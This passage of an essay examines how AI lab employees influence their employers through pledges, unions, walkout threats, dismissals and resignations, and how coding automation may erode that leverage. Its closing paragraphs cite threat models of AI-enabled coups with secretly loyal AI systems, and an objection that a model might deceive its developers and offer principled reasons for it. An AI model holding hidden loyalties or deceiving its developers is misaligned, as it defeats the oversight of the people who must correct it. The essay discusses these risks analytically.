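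Engineers who make the conditional promise don't risk walking out alone, but they could still lose their jobs. A researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa would then have about 60 days to find a new sponsor, and Chinese researchers might face worse. One commenter estimated that labs less concerned about safety were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would also need staff from xAI to join. The person who proposed the pledge was not in a position to run it, and no such pledge appears to exist.

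A union could do some of the same things. Google DeepMind's British employees voted to unionise in spring 2026, the first such vote at a frontier AI company, as the journalist Lovely reported in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. They wanted an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. One of Widder and colleagues' respondents worked at a company with a similar rule for military software. A right to refuse is worth having, but it mainly protects the engineer.

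The union's members also considered "research strikes", in which staff would keep making small updates to products such as Gemini but hold back anything likely to improve them significantly. This could hurt Google far more than a petition would. But the members planned to avoid detection, and executives who don't know a strike is happening have no reason to offer concessions.

### What scarce researchers have changed

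The most senior researchers can get attention without a union. An accomplished AI technologist cited in Brookings' *Researchers united* once guessed that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. There are more now, but competition for the best of them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). Besides the expense of hiring replacements, frequent departures can interrupt research programmes and unsettle the people who stay, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

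OpenAI's recent change of position on regulation is the best evidence that these researchers have influence. In 2026 the company moved from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped push the company to change, and an OpenAI investor said that AI chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their top talent.

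An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, welcoming internal debate but saying that "what ultimately drives our policy positions" was what the company saw in its own technology. Sources close to the labs said executives were also adapting to a political backlash, and would rather shape rules that looked inevitable than keep fighting them.

All of these probably contributed. The cancelled donation is the easiest to credit to researchers, because they had criticised that group. A source close to the Trump administration also complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which is decent evidence of influence because the source didn't welcome it. However, a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

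But a company can support a bill on independent audits without changing the models it releases. The laws may change products once the audits begin, and researchers would then deserve some of the credit. Curi's example closest to a product decision concerns Anthropic, where researchers reportedly complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the two clashed over contract terms. Curi doesn't say what the researchers did.

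The largest joint action by lab employees had a similar aim. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An early copy of the signature list for their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 people on it, 267 of them anonymous. The total includes 533 people from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI.

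The list also includes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their names presumably helped the letter in Washington, but the letter is poor evidence that engineers can change their employers' minds, because many of the employers already agreed. The signers addressed the government because "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone," as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts it.

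The letter may have had some effect on training. After mentioning it, Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training "partly in response to this", where "this" could mean the letter or the wider alarm among researchers. OpenAI attributed its August pause to the Hugging Face break-in and the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's researchers had a clearer effect on a product when they tested Astra and found that it fell short.

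### The threat that brought Sam Altman back

The most successful staff threat at a frontier lab was meant to bring back a dismissed chief executive, not to make AI safer. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors left. Brookings uses the episode to show how much power AI researchers have.

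OpenAI's staff used that power against the board, which was supposed to restrain the company. The board ran a non-profit with a duty to its mission rather than to investors, and it could overrule the chief executive. After November 2023, any director who considered doing so knew that the staff might quit.

The employees had understandable reasons for threatening to walk out. The board explained its decision badly, many of them trusted Altman, and the turmoil threatened a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They may also have been right that dismissing him would not make anyone safer. But a walkout threat helps whatever cause most of the staff support, and here they were supporting their chief executive and perhaps protecting the value of their shares.

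Safety protests rarely have the advantages that the OpenAI protest had. Almost everyone at the company joined, Microsoft's offer removed most of the personal risk, and the board could meet the main demand in an afternoon without giving up revenue. Employees who want their company to abandon a profitable product usually have none of these advantages.

Researchers who are hard to replace can also push for faster development. *AI safety has 12 months left*, an essay on LessWrong, describes researchers leaving the largest labs because they couldn't get enough computing power for their own projects. Executives who worry about losing such people have a reason to spend more on making models capable and less reason to slow down.

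### Dismissals, resignations and pay

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public on 1 October 2026. That day, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) carried a company statement that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The researchers replied in an open letter on 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI defended the decision on X on 9 October, which some accounts mistakenly give as the date the dismissal became public.

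OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reasons for the dismissals. OpenAI said that they followed an investigation and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. "Talking to METR" was his job, he said. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

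Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule because an evaluator needs the information, and a company might sincerely enforce the rule even though doing so also removes a critic. Outsiders can't judge without seeing what the researchers shared. Whichever side is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees. Researchers who can't distinguish authorised cooperation from a "breach of trust" will probably tell evaluators less. The three wrote that former colleagues had already become afraid to speak.

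Resigning avoids the argument over who broke a rule, and it can attract wide attention. According to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026), researchers responsible for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left within about a week of each other in February 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything". Fortune (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

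No report links either set of resignations to a change in a product. A famous resignation may help pass a law, but it also removes someone who might have objected at the next launch meeting. That may be worthwhile for an engineer who is easy to replace, but a researcher whom executives listen to gives up more influence by leaving.

Secrecy limits what people can say after they leave a lab. OpenAI's old exit agreement would have stopped former employees from criticising the company even using publicly known facts, as Bullock and Arnold point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025). OpenAI has dropped the agreement, but labs can still be sensitive about whistleblowing. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

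Shares that an engineer has not yet fully earned are a strong reason to stay and keep quiet. Andrew Duca, a software founder, told IT Brew that on a seven-figure income you will "turn your head to a lot of things". But money already in the bank makes it easier to leave. Several of Widder and colleagues' respondents said that savings had helped them act, and one no longer needed the pay cheque after a life insurance payment. The richest lab researchers should therefore be the freest people in the industry, although Axios reports that even engineers with a great deal of equity often ask what would happen if their luck changed.

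### When a project needs fewer people

Models now write most of the code at the leading labs. If a project that used to need 60 engineers now needs five, the chance that at least one of them objects falls from 95% to 23% in the made-up example above. Managers also have fewer people to persuade.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that anyone who wanted to seize or keep control of a government has, until now, needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. A summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, notes that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power". Leaders who could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to them would lose that restraint. The report also warns that the head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties. Such loyalties would presumably be easier to hide in a lab where only a handful of people still followed how a model was trained.

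Lovely applies much the same reasoning to the labs' own staff. Researchers are hard to replace, but they are trying to build AI that can do AI research. If they succeed, companies will be able to buy computer chips instead of hiring their most expensive employees. Lovely doubted that this would happen in 2026 but advised researchers to use their influence while they still had it. *AI safety has 12 months left* makes a similar point about safety researchers. Their threat to quit works only if the lab can't replace them. The essay's guess is that their skills might stop being scarce within 12 to 18 months.

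Commenters on the essay disagreed about how much influence safety researchers had to lose. One suggested that labs might fund safety research mainly to please their star capability researchers. If so, safety researchers never had bargaining power of their own, and automating their work would change little until AI could also replace the stars. Another called the claim that safety researchers have no leverage "really, really false".

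Events so far suggest that engineers don't automatically lose influence when models take over coding. Curi described elite researchers at the height of their power in October 2026, when models were already writing most of the code. Labs presumably paid these researchers for their judgement about which experiments to run rather than for typing code, and automation threatens their position only when models can supply that judgement too.

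In the short run, automation might give a few engineers more leverage. An engineer who directs dozens of coding agents does work that once took a team, so the lab loses more if that engineer quits. But this leverage disappears once a colleague can quickly take over the same agents.

A fall in the number of programmers may also weaken disclosure less than refusal. Testers, security staff and product managers can know about a project without writing any of its code, so the number of potential whistleblowers need not fall as fast. A lab could keep more people informed, for instance by showing test results to staff outside the team, although a lab with something to hide would be the least likely to do so.

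A different approach is to train the model itself to refuse, as Anthropic has tried to do. Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters or an employee refusing to break antitrust law. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the constitution as saying that Claude should refuse "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". If this works, a lab that replaced its engineers with Claude could still meet objections.

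A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong discussion, raised the serious objection that if a model deceives its developers and then gives a principled reason, some of them will accept it, and the lab may fail to treat the deception as a warning. Any disobedience from a model trained simply to obey would be an obvious sign that something had gone wrong.

Copies of one model are also a poor substitute for a group of engineers, because they share the same training. If one copy agrees to help with a project, the other 59 probably will too, which is an extreme case of the shared attitudes in the example. A lab's leaders also have a power over models that they don't have over an engineer's conscience, since they could change a model's constitution, or train another model without one, with the help of only a few people.
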